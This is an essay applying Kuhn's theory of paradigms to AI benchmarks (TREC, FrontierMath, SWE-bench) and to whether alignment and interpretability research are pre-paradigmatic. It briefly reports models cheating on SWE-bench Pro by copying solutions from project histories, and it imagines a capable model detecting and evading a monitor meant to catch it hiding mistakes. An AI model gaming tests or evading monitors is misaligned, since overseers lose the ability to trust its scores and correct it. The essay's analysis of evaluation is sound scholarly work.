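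### What a narrow focus is good for

Kuhn thought insulation was worth the loss because it let scientists study problems in more detail, so he did not see it as a defect to fix. The wave theorists who spent years on diffraction fringes made better measurements because they ignored almost everything else in physics.

The statistician David Donoho (2024) makes a similar case for data science, as Lotfi and colleagues report. He attributes its rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", his term for the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. With the data and code, another laboratory can rerun a result without the delay of writing to the authors, and it can use the challenge to quickly check whether a change is an improvement. People could also use new designs right away, even without an explanation of why they worked. Koch and Peterson quote Noam Shazeer, one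 of the Transformer's inventors, who attributed the success of some new designs to "divine benevolence" because he couldn't explain it.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends benchmarks while accepting that they perpetuate biases, depend on poorly rewarded labour and give large companies an advantage. It argues that they have driven the field's progress, but says that the scientific case for them is much less clear than the case against them.

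In a commentary on Donoho, Recht accepts his account of the field's speed but doubts that speed takes the field everywhere it should go. He compares machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm, a program that improves solutions by varying them and keeping the best, and writes that the field "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". The two views are compatible, since a field can advance quickly toward the wrong goals.

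Kuhn thought that normal science had a safeguard against this, because anomalies can eventually lead scientists to relax the paradigm's restrictions and consider other questions. Benchmarks provide this safeguard only in part. Researchers look for new ideas when scores stop rising, but the scores of chess programs rose for decades, and tournament results could not have shown the programmers that they were learning little about thought. A benchmark can produce an anomaly only if somebody predicts what a good score will mean outside the test and then checks. In 1958, Newell and Simon would have predicted that a strong chess program plays as people do, and the researchers who compared programs with people were mostly psychologists.

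### Quick agreement and correct agreement

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied a related trade-off with a mathematical model in which scientists choose between two methods. Everyone knows how often the old method works, but nobody knows whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better, then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. The new method yields information only when someone uses it, so if everyone wrongly gives it up, nobody will discover the mistake.

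Zollman found that groups with more links between members agree sooner but are less likely to agree on the better method. To see why, suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. Four laboratories each try the new method 20 times, and each drops it if it succeeded in fewer than half of the trials that laboratory knows about.

If the laboratories share all their results, they judge from the same 80 trials. There is about a 16% chance that bad luck will make the new method look worse, and then all four drop it. If each laboratory knows only its own 20 trials, its chance of dropping the method rises to about 25%, but the chance that all four drop it is only about 0.4%. At least one laboratory makes the wrong choice in two cases out of three, so the group takes longer to agree, but somebody almost always keeps testing the better method and can eventually persuade the others.

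A public leaderboard links all researchers, because they see the same results at once. In the model, this does the most harm when two methods are close. If the new method worked 70% of the time, the chance that 80 shared trials would mislead everyone would be less than one in a thousand. AlexNet won by about ten percentage points, so a leaderboard was a quick and fairly safe way to spread the news. Neural networks around 2003 were in a riskier position, because they were losing by modest margins and still had a lot of room to improve. The model gives each method a fixed success rate, so it leaves out that kind of improvement and may understate the danger for a young approach.

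Everyone in Zollman's model also agrees on what counts as success. If the whole field measures the wrong thing, keeping the laboratories apart will only help them find the best way to score well on that measure. Chess programmers would have needed a different measure, such as how closely a program's choices match a human player's.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that conference reviewers rank papers in several ways, for example by novelty and by benchmark performance, and that the conference accept the top papers from each ranking. A lottery could decide between nearly equal papers, so that a bias shared by many reviewers would not always exclude the same kind of work. But somebody has to judge novelty, and experts often disagree about it. DARPA adopted scored tests in the 1980s partly because its managers couldn't tell which experts to believe.

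## What happens when a benchmark is used up

Eventually, a benchmark's scores stop helping researchers choose between methods, and they drop it, often for a replacement. If a benchmark puts part of a paradigm into practice, each replacement might look like a small revolution. Whether the comparison holds depends on why researchers gave up the old benchmark, because Kuhn thought that a revolution follows a crisis and that a crisis grows out of anomalies.

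A benchmark may be used up because researchers have solved its tasks, which is the aim of what Kuhn called normal science and not a crisis. They may also have found that the test is faulty, which is more like an anomaly because it can begin with an unexpected result. Or they may have stopped caring about the comparison the benchmark was designed for. Kuhn expected a revolution to change which questions people consider worth asking, but people also lose interest in questions for more ordinary reasons, such as the end of a grant.

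### Solved, or only stuck

When TREC's ad hoc retrieval task ended in 1999, performance had levelled off well short of a solution. Prechelt tells his students that the organisers stopped the task because of this plateau, and that it "had done its job". Sparck Jones (1999), in *Summary Performance Comparisons TREC-2 Through TREC-8*, compared the best results by precision among the first 30 documents a system returned. In both 1998 and 1999, the best fully automatic searches scored between 40% and 45%, so about 12 or 13 of the 30 documents were relevant. The best search with human help passed 60% in 1999, so the automatic systems still had room to improve.

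The longer record is hard to interpret because the topics changed every year and the collection grew. The best automatic searches scored above 60% in 1994, when topic descriptions averaged about 103 words. By 1999 the descriptions averaged about 52 words. Sparck Jones attributes the slump of the middle years to poorer topics and relevant documents that were harder to find, and the later recovery to better systems. Changing the topics made it harder to tune a system to the test, but it also meant that scores could fall while systems improved.

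The organisers had another reason to stop in 1999, whether or not anyone could still improve the scores. According to NIST's *The TREC-8 Tasks*, that year completed a three-year effort to build a single collection with 150 topics.

Sparck Jones noticed that very different search strategies performed about equally well, and she presumed this was because they all relied on the same data about how often words occur. If so, the plateau may have marked the limit of an assumption everyone shared, and a follower of Kuhn might see the beginnings of a crisis in that. But she showed no alarm and called the best automatic results "quite respectable". TREC was already doing most of its work on other tasks, and in 1999 it added question answering and web search. Kuhn allowed for this outcome too, since he thought scientists sometimes set aside a problem they cannot solve and leave it for a later generation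 with better tools.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI later reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, and QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

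Epoch AI corrected the test while scores were rising. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one problem was misstated, which required rerunning every model that had scored over 10%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a revised set of 43 problems in June 2026, two of them public. The main scores count only the 41 private problems, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. The original set had 48 private problems. Even if Epoch had only removed seven problems and Astra would have failed all of them, Astra would still have scored 83% on the original set, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

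Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had access to some of the problems. The company funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

Epoch AI already had a harder test, introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had no known solution as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he thought were significant and difficult. An AI system has $300 and 72 hours per problem to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none. Translating proofs into Lean is part of the difficulty. For example,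 an AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### When the test is faulty

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real software. Its tasks come from bug reports and requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

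OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. In the six months to February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The company took the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description left open. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

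The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that were hard for models. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, barely above the record at the time. So faults in the test may account for much of the apparent slowdown in model progress.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting might have been added in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, which suggests that those tasks were in their training data.

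The 31 successes are the closest thing to an anomaly in the histories of TREC, FrontierMath and SWE-bench, because the engineers expected failure. They contradicted the assumption that a model that passes the tests has worked out the solution for itself. But OpenAI blamed the instrument, as followers of Newton could when a prediction failed. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that Scale AI had built on the same plan.

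The recommendation lasted less than five months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, around the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

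These figures imply that models were passing some of the broken tasks. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model with no inside knowledge should have scored at most about 73%, even by the lower count. This is partly because some tests were too lax. The engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the tasks could let an incomplete solution through. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

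Two failures of the same kind within five months look more like a crisis than a single failure does. This time OpenAI didn't name a successor benchmark. It asked for new benchmarks whose tasks experienced developers would write specifically to test models, instead of tasks collected from the history of existing projects. OpenAI had serious doubts about how to choose tasks, but it still wanted a score it could trust.

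### Who can declare the end?

By Sim's definition, a benchmark is a standard because a community accepts it, so one company shouldn't be able to end its use as a standard. But OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified and was selling models that people compared on it, announced that the benchmark was no longer useful. A company in that position could be tempted to retire a test when its rivals catch up.

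In this case the evidence is better than the conflict of interest would suggest. OpenAI's audit implicated its own model, and the company published examples that others could check. Outsiders had also found faults in SWE-bench Pro. The day after OpenAI recommended it, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the choice. In what appears to be a comment on the post, someone reports auditing the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This person had told the maintainers and received no reply, whereas OpenAI's similar finding became news.

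Still, OpenAI could only advise other developers to stop using either test. The Center for AI Safety had adopted SWE-bench Pro for its own comparison of models and, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis dropped the test without waiting for OpenAI. The community that accepts these benchmarks seems to be a small group of developers and evaluators who watch one another and decide separately. If rival developers keep reporting scores on a benchmark after OpenAI stops, it is still alive in Sim's sense.

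The processor industry replaces its benchmarks more formally. SPEC has replaced its processor suite several times, from CPU92 to CPU2017. The vendors whose machines it ranks belong to the consortium, so they can argue about a replacement before it takes effect, and no single vendor announces the end of a suite the others are using.

### Telling a used-up benchmark from a neglected one

Most benchmarks end without an announcement. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) followed 3,765 vision and language benchmarks using results from Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. Many of the others probably never became benchmarks in Sim's sense, so it would be misleading to say a community had lost interest in them. Some may also have had users whose results never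 reached the site, which Ott and colleagues estimate held only about a third of record-setting results.

They also used a computer to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460, the record rose fairly steadily, and in 378 it rose early and then flattened. In the other 241, or 22%, it stayed nearly flat and later jumped, so a plateau can be temporary. A plateau can mean that systems have reached the highest possible score, that nobody knows how to improve them, or that nobody is trying, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

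Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and separated two of these possibilities. They call a benchmark *stagnated* if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart, and *saturated* if the scores are also near the benchmark's ceiling. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the expected error in that gap. For a test with n items, it is

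S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / E]²), where E = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

The index, S, runs from 0 to 1, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, S is about 0.98 on a test of 100 items. It drops to about 0.82 on a test of 10,000 items, because a two-point gap is less likely to be luck on the longer test.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. The proportion rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test data did no better than public ones, but only four were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

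The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula. Under ordinary sampling theory, the divisor would be n, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. Dividing by n lowers the index for the 10,000-item test from 0.82 to almost zero. When they tried this on their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. The formula also makes larger tests look less saturated when the scores are the same, which partly explains their finding that larger tests are less saturated.

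A greater problem is that the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that is too easy from one that is too hard. The top five scores on FrontierMath Erdős were 3% and four zeros, which gives an index of about 0.78, so the benchmark would count as highly saturated on the day it was announced. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can cluster at a low score, and say that such a benchmark may become useful again when a new type of model arrives.

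In the same data, 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers or test items that had leaked into training data, and these 40 were more saturated than the rest. They were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9. The faults may have raised the scores, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older tests.

### Succession without rupture

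Campolo argues that the usual response to saturation is to design a harder benchmark with more "headroom", so that researchers can keep measuring small improvements. The result, in his words, is "not rupture but an orderly, ranked succession" of leading models. He compares this to extrapolation, which estimates an unknown value by assuming that a known pattern continues. Researchers expect the next benchmark to show the same sort of progress as the last one, and they judge that progress against the current record rather than a final goal.

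How orderly a succession is should depend on which part of the benchmark people replace. A new sample of tasks keeps the original question. A new performance measure may change which systems look good, and a new motivating comparison changes the question.

| Change | Task sample | Performance measure | Motivating comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU92 to CPU2017 | Updated | Same basic design | Same |
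| FrontierMath Tier 4, first to second version | Corrected | Same | Same |
| SWE-bench Verified to Pro | Longer tasks from other projects | Same: hidden tests | Same |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 to Erdős | Unsolved problems instead of solved ones | A checked proof instead of an answer | Partly new: can AI produce new mathematics? |
| TREC ad hoc task to question answering | New questions | Scores answers instead of lists of documents | New: which system answers a question best? |

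Campolo's description fits the first three rows well. An engineer who asked in 2024 which model was best at fixing software could still ask the same question in 2026, using different tasks. Lotfi and colleagues likewise write that the field responds to saturation by creating new benchmarks, without questioning the way it evaluates research. They cite studies by Ott and Akhtar for this, but both teams measured scores and how people used benchmarks, and did not ask researchers why they had made new ones.

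The description fits the move to Erdős problems less well. Astra's score fell from 97.6% to 3% with no change in the model, so the two scores don't form a continuous record. The new test also preserves little of the old ranking, since four of the five models tied at zero. Comparing those four requires another test, at least until one of them solves a problem.

TREC is the strongest evidence that a field can adopt a new motivating comparison without a rupture. Listing documents about volcanoes and giving the height of Mount Etna are different tasks, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other. Yet the organisers introduced question answering while the ad hoc document retrieval task was still running at the same conference. No crisis forced the change, and researchers didn't have to abandon the old question before taking up the new one.

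The end of SWE-bench Pro was less orderly. The motivating comparison hadn't changed, since developers still wanted to know which model was best at fixing software, but OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation and had no replacement to offer. The succession Campolo describes depends on somebody having the next benchmark ready and on other people trusting it.

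## What it means to call alignment research pre-paradigmatic

TREC's organisers could swap one task for another because people who built search engines broadly agreed on what a search engine was for. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, often doubt that they agree even this much, and express that doubt by calling their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Kuhn, but people don't always use it as he did. In a published conversation about paradigms, a member of the team behind LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, admitted not knowing what others meant by it and said most of them didn't seem to have read Kuhn.

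Calling alignment research pre-paradigmatic could mean at least four things. Alignment researchers may lack shared concepts, so that two of them mean different things by "agency". They may lack shared problems, so that one group's main project seems irrelevant to another. They may lack a shared standard for a good answer. Or they may lack a shared model solution that newcomers can copy.

### Which meaning Kuhn's text supports

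A lack of shared concepts is the weakest reason to call a field pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn points out that chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century worked productively with constant proportions and combining weights while they argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Electricians were also divided after Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids in 1759 instead of Franklin's one. Supporters of both theories soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two apart, and they all kept using Franklin's results. Alignment researchers who disagree about what agency is could be in a similar position, provided they agree on what to do next.

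Shared problems matter more. Without a paradigm, Kuhn wrote, every fact that might bear on a subject seems equally relevant, so people collect whatever is at hand. Early natural histories of heat listed the warming of mixtures alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mentioned that chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical, although it was electrical.

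An early field also typically lacks a common standard, and its rival schools question each other's aims. Agreeing on values in general terms doesn't create one. Einstein and Bohr both wanted physical theories to be consistent, but Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected it to work itself out. Similarly, alignment researchers could all want a safety method that keeps working as AI systems become more capable, and still disagree about whether a particular method will.

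Kuhn's text best supports the last meaning, the lack of a model solution. In his 1969 postscript, he writes that the number of competing schools falls "in the wake of some notable scientific achievement". The field then acquires a paradigm that identifies puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and gives clever people assurance that they will succeed. A solved problem therefore serves much of the purpose of a list of shared problems, because it shows which others are worth trying.

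### Knowing a paper by its author

In 2021, Adam Shimi described the trouble from a reader's point of view by comparing alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A paper in complexity theory usually proves one of a few kinds of result, such as a new algorithm or a lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. A trained reader can see where the result belongs without looking at the author's name. When Shimi opened a new post on alignment, his best guess at where it belonged came from using the author and a few keywords to identify the school that had produced it.

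Shimi considered two ways for alignment to adopt a single paradigm and rejected both. Researchers could all study one basic idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But scientists have often needed decades or centuries to get from a field's original paradigm to the questions that later seemed fundamental, and alignment researchers may not have that long. Alternatively, they could settle on a definition of the problem now and work only on that, but the quick progress they made might be on the wrong problem.

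He proposed a loose framework instead, built on the phrase "make AIs well-behaved". Some researchers study what kind of AI people will build, some study what "well-behaved" should mean, and the rest look for solutions given an answer to both. For example, a researcher who trains a chatbot to stop lying assumes that dangerous future systems will resemble chatbots and that honesty is a large part of good behaviour. Someone who thinks her work is useless can at least say which assumption he rejects.

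One commenter asked who had argued for making alignment paradigmatic, and Shimi replied that he had heard the view only in personal conversation. The same commenter objected that Shimi's framework was itself an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. The framework could help people find out where they disagree, but it does not give them a solved problem to build on, so by Kuhn's account the field would probably stay divided into schools.

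### Explaining an approach or solving a problem

The researcher John Wentworth wrote that because alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, with no shared way of looking at its problems, researchers have to spend a lot of effort explaining their approach, tools and strategy. He described this exchange of ideas as a step towards a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa thinks this gets Kuhn wrong. He cites Kuhn's statement that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. Kwa argues that a paradigm wins through work that rivals have to admit is impressive, not through discussion that averages everyone's views. He suggests that researchers find out which problems other camps consider important, then solve them with their own methods. He names five very different people as a test audience, including Nate Soares, who thinks many alignment plans miss the hard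 part of the problem, and David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University.

Franklin's success with the Leyden jar fits Kwa's reading well. But on the same page, Kuhn adds that a paradigm's success is at first largely a promise, visible only in a few incomplete examples. Later, when discussing revolutions, he says that early converts often have to defy the evidence about which approach solves more problems. A new idea needs first supporters, who develop it until they have arguments that persuade hard-headed colleagues.

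Those supporters have to understand the idea before it has solved anything their rivals care about, and they come to understand it through the kind of explanation Wentworth recommends. Kwa's advice applies to the next stage, as he allows when he adds that researchers must first develop their approach far enough to solve some problems.

His plan also depends on the five people being able to recognise a solution. Suppose a team builds a monitor that catches 99 of 100 attempts by a current model to hide its mistakes. One researcher may regard this as a large step towards safe AI. Another may expect a more capable model to detect the monitor and evade it, which would make the score weak evidence about the systems that worry her most. Both think the problem is acute and the experiment was sound, but they disagree about whether the monitor solves any part of the problem.

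### When experiments can't settle the dispute

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that the field's basic disagreements will clear up unless researchers work at it, although the word "pre-paradigmatic" suggests that they eventually will. In most sciences, rival frameworks predict different results, and experiments sort them out over time without anyone planning it. Alignment frameworks may differ only in their predictions about systems as capable as people across many domains. Researchers can't test those predictions until such systems exist, and by then they may have only one chance to get alignment right.

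How serious the lack of a paradigm is depends on how much today's systems can teach us about later ones. If the lessons carry over completely, alignment is an ordinary science and its schools should converge on their own, but if nothing carries over, more experiments won't help. Researchers disagree about where the truth lies between these extremes, and the contributor thinks this disagreement is perhaps the biggest obstacle to a sound field. Another writer, who is more hopeful, expects the risks to become clearer as AI improves, making theoretical proposals testable. That seems likely for many questions, though a pessimist can always reply that the next system will be different.

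The contributor wants researchers to examine the foundations of their work deliberately, by writing down their assumptions, inviting others to criticize them and perhaps holding conferences to do so. The aim is for researchers to agree on whether each line of research would help if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which is best. For example, two researchers might both accept that a reliable way to read a network's intentions would help, although one of them thinks nobody will find it.

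Kuhn gives some reason to doubt that discussion can produce this agreement. He had watched psychologists argue about whether their subject was a science, and he suspected they were really worried about why it didn't advance as physics did. He thought such worries end when a group agrees about what it has achieved, not when it finds the right definition of science. Economists seemed to argue less about whether they were scientists, and he wondered whether this was because they agreed about economics.

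Another post on the same forum compares alignment to alchemy. Alchemists agreed on goals, such as turning base metals into gold and finding the secret of eternal youth, but were deeply confused about how to reach them. The post suggests looking for alignment's version of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Phlogiston didn't exist, but the theory was definite enough to help lead chemists to oxygen. This is close to the view of Kuhn, who quotes Francis Bacon's saying that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." But chemists had most of a century to correct their mistake about phlogiston. If alignment researchers have less time, as Shimi fears, a productive mistake would help them much less.

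### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute internally, is the part of alignment research where people have argued most carefully about whether the label "pre-paradigmatic" fits. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition that models thought with networks of simple units. Its researchers inherited the ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share in representing one thing. They also switch off parts of a network to see what stops working, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. The two fields have similar standards for a publishable result. For example, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston in 2005,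 and interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump in 2021.

Sharkey sees two "waves" within this paradigm, each with its own concepts and methods. In the first, from about 2012, researchers set out to show that networks such as AlexNet had some understandable structure. They succeeded, but they found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

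A network with two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose it has to represent three features, and gives each one a pair of neuron values:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron reacts to all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will be confused. But if only one feature is present, the two neurons' values together identify it. If all three are present at equal strength, the values add up to (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works only when few features occur at once.

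The second wave, from about 2022, built on this idea. In *sparse dictionary learning*, a computer looks for a large set of directions dᵢ such that it can write the neurons' values x as a sum of only a few of them:

x ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ, with most of the aᵢ equal to zero

Researchers soon noticed that the method reported features as weaker than they were. A common way to keep most of the aᵢ at zero is to penalise their size. For a single feature of true strength s, the computer then chooses the a that minimises

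(s − a)²/2 + λa

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The answer is a = s − λ, so with a penalty of 1, a feature of strength 5 appears to have strength 4. Researchers call this "shrinkage", and several groups worked on remedies in 2024. It was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, with a known error and a clear test of success.

Other anomalies have been harder to resolve. According to Sharkey, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, which suggests that the method isn't finding basic units. Attempts to use the features in practice have had mixed results. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in 2025. He suggests that a third wave might come from splitting up the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its neurons' activity. His own team works on this, but he says it isn't yet a new wave.

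Sharkey's argument is weaker as a reading of Kuhn than as a history of the field. Kuhn eventually granted that the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms too, so inheriting one doesn't make a field mature. The paradigm also has to support puzzle-solving. The work on shrinkage suggests that interpretability's paradigm did so for a while. The trouble over defining a feature looks more like the arguments of an early field, but Kuhn observed that scientists also question fundamentals during a revolution. An observer in 2025 could therefore have called interpretability pre-paradigmatic or in crisis on much the same evidence. "Crisis" fits better only if researchers really had agreed in the previous few years.

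It is also doubtful that interpretability researchers inherited the neuroscientists' paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Neuroscientists had observed neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998, yet when interpretability researchers discovered the same thing in artificial networks, it held them up for years. Sharkey calls this a curious deviation from the paradigm. But Kuhn held that a paradigm governs a group of people and not a subject, and interpretability researchers seem not to have learned what the neuroscientists knew.

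A reader with a background in neuroscience raised a related doubt, arguing that many of the shared ideas date from when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, and that almost every science involves turning something up or down to see what happens. Another reader complained that *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* leaves out explainable AI, an older line of work whose researchers had already discussed many of the same weaknesses. Sharkey himself says the answer is partly subjective, and that interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if we treat it as a branch of machine learning.

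Adam Shai suggested that people who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" mean that it currently has no good paradigm. The earlier post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues for this directly. It describes a thought experiment in which researchers apply popular methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor. Engineers understand these chips completely, yet disabling parts of one reveals almost nothing about how it is organised. The post also describes a researcher who has never heard of entropy and is studying a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The researcher might conclude that the quantity measures two unrelated things.

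Shai asked what difference it makes whether a field has a poor paradigm or none, and Sharkey wasn't sure it made much. The distinction could still affect where researchers look for mistakes. Those who think they have no paradigm will try to build one, while those who think they inherited a bad one have reason to examine what they took from neuroscience.

### The signs of maturity in 2025 and 2026

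Interpretability now has something close to an agreed list of problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out questions that they think the field should prioritise. The review appeared in a machine learning journal and has more than twenty authors, from universities and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Agreement among so many people from rival organisations is decent evidence of shared problems but weaker evidence of shared standards, because people can agree that a question is open without agreeing on what would answer it. Critics still dispute whether the field's methods are sound and whether its results matter.

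Researchers seem to agree less across alignment as a whole. Several groups also work on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided, for example by having a system show each step of a proof. But the people who test AI systems still belong to the separate evaluation cultures that Burden and colleagues described in 2025, and a result that reassures people in one culture can alarm people in another.

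Journals and conferences are a poor guide to whether alignment research has a paradigm. Kuhn linked specialised journals and societies to a science's first paradigm, but only up to the "very recent time" when these acquired a prestige of their own. A new field can now found a journal because established fields have them.

Textbooks may be a better sign. Kuhn wrote that students of the natural sciences rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work, because their teachers are confident about what is worth knowing. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who wanted more attention to foundations complained that newcomers to alignment had to dig through comment sections for the best arguments. If several schools were willing to teach from the same textbook, that would be good evidence that this had changed.

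One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a more direct test, which is to take results from some years ago that researchers now count as progress and use citations or forum votes to check how highly people rated them at the time. If few of them were rated highly then, today's consensus may not last either. But a close match would show only that opinion was stable. Kuhn observed that the side that wins a scientific dispute will naturally describe the outcome as progress.

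### Kuhn's stages in a field with a goal

Physicists and chemists, Kuhn's main examples, can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Kuhn contrasted them with engineers and many doctors, who have to take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not the tools to solve them exist. He gave a cure for cancer as an example of a pressing problem that may not be a puzzle at all.

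Alignment researchers resemble the doctors. If they picked only tractable puzzles, they might build a mature science, with textbooks and steady results, without ever making a dangerous system safe. Kuhn's theory doesn't rule this out. He compared the growth of science to Darwinian evolution, which moves away from primitive beginnings but not towards any set goal. Becoming paradigmatic is therefore a questionable aim for a field with a specific goal.

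Rival approaches may also be less of a problem in such a field. A commenter on Shimi's proposal thought alignment was more like engineering, where several paradigms coexist because different problems need different solutions. For example, programmers can repeat a step with a loop or with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. The two lead to very different designs but can do the same things, and there is no benefit in making everyone use the same one.

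People with a practical goal can make progress without first agreeing on a theory. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked. They could do so because they agreed on what it meant for a fever to fall or a pain to stop. Alignment researchers can work the same way on current AI systems, by changing how they train a model and checking whether it behaves better. This is harder for those who worry mainly about later systems, because those systems don't exist yet.

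## Whether alignment research is ready for shared benchmarks

Two laboratories that want to compare how well their models behave have to accept the same test. Sim would first ask whether their field is mature, collaborative and used to making comparisons. Alignment research is too varied for a single answer. Interpretability comes fairly close to meeting her conditions, while researchers who test models for deception have several tests but agree little about what the scores show.

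### Interpretability and its two test suites

Interpretability has many rival methods, which is one of Sim's signs of maturity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs of sparse autoencoder, the small network researchers usually train to do sparse dictionary learning. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared these autoencoders with several other kinds of method. Interpretability also seems to have researchers who see themselves as members of the field, judging by how many people from rival organisations signed the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues.

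There is decent evidence of collaboration too. MIB has 23 authors, most of them from a dozen universities and institutes, and they published their data and code. Later in 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran an open contest on MIB, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes as a community-wide effort. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several methods and seems to have come from an outside team. Another entry with the same main title acknowledges funding for people with the same initials as two of MIB's authors, so some contestants had probably helped build the test. CppETS had the same overlap between designers and contestants, but MIB has at least spread beyond its designers.

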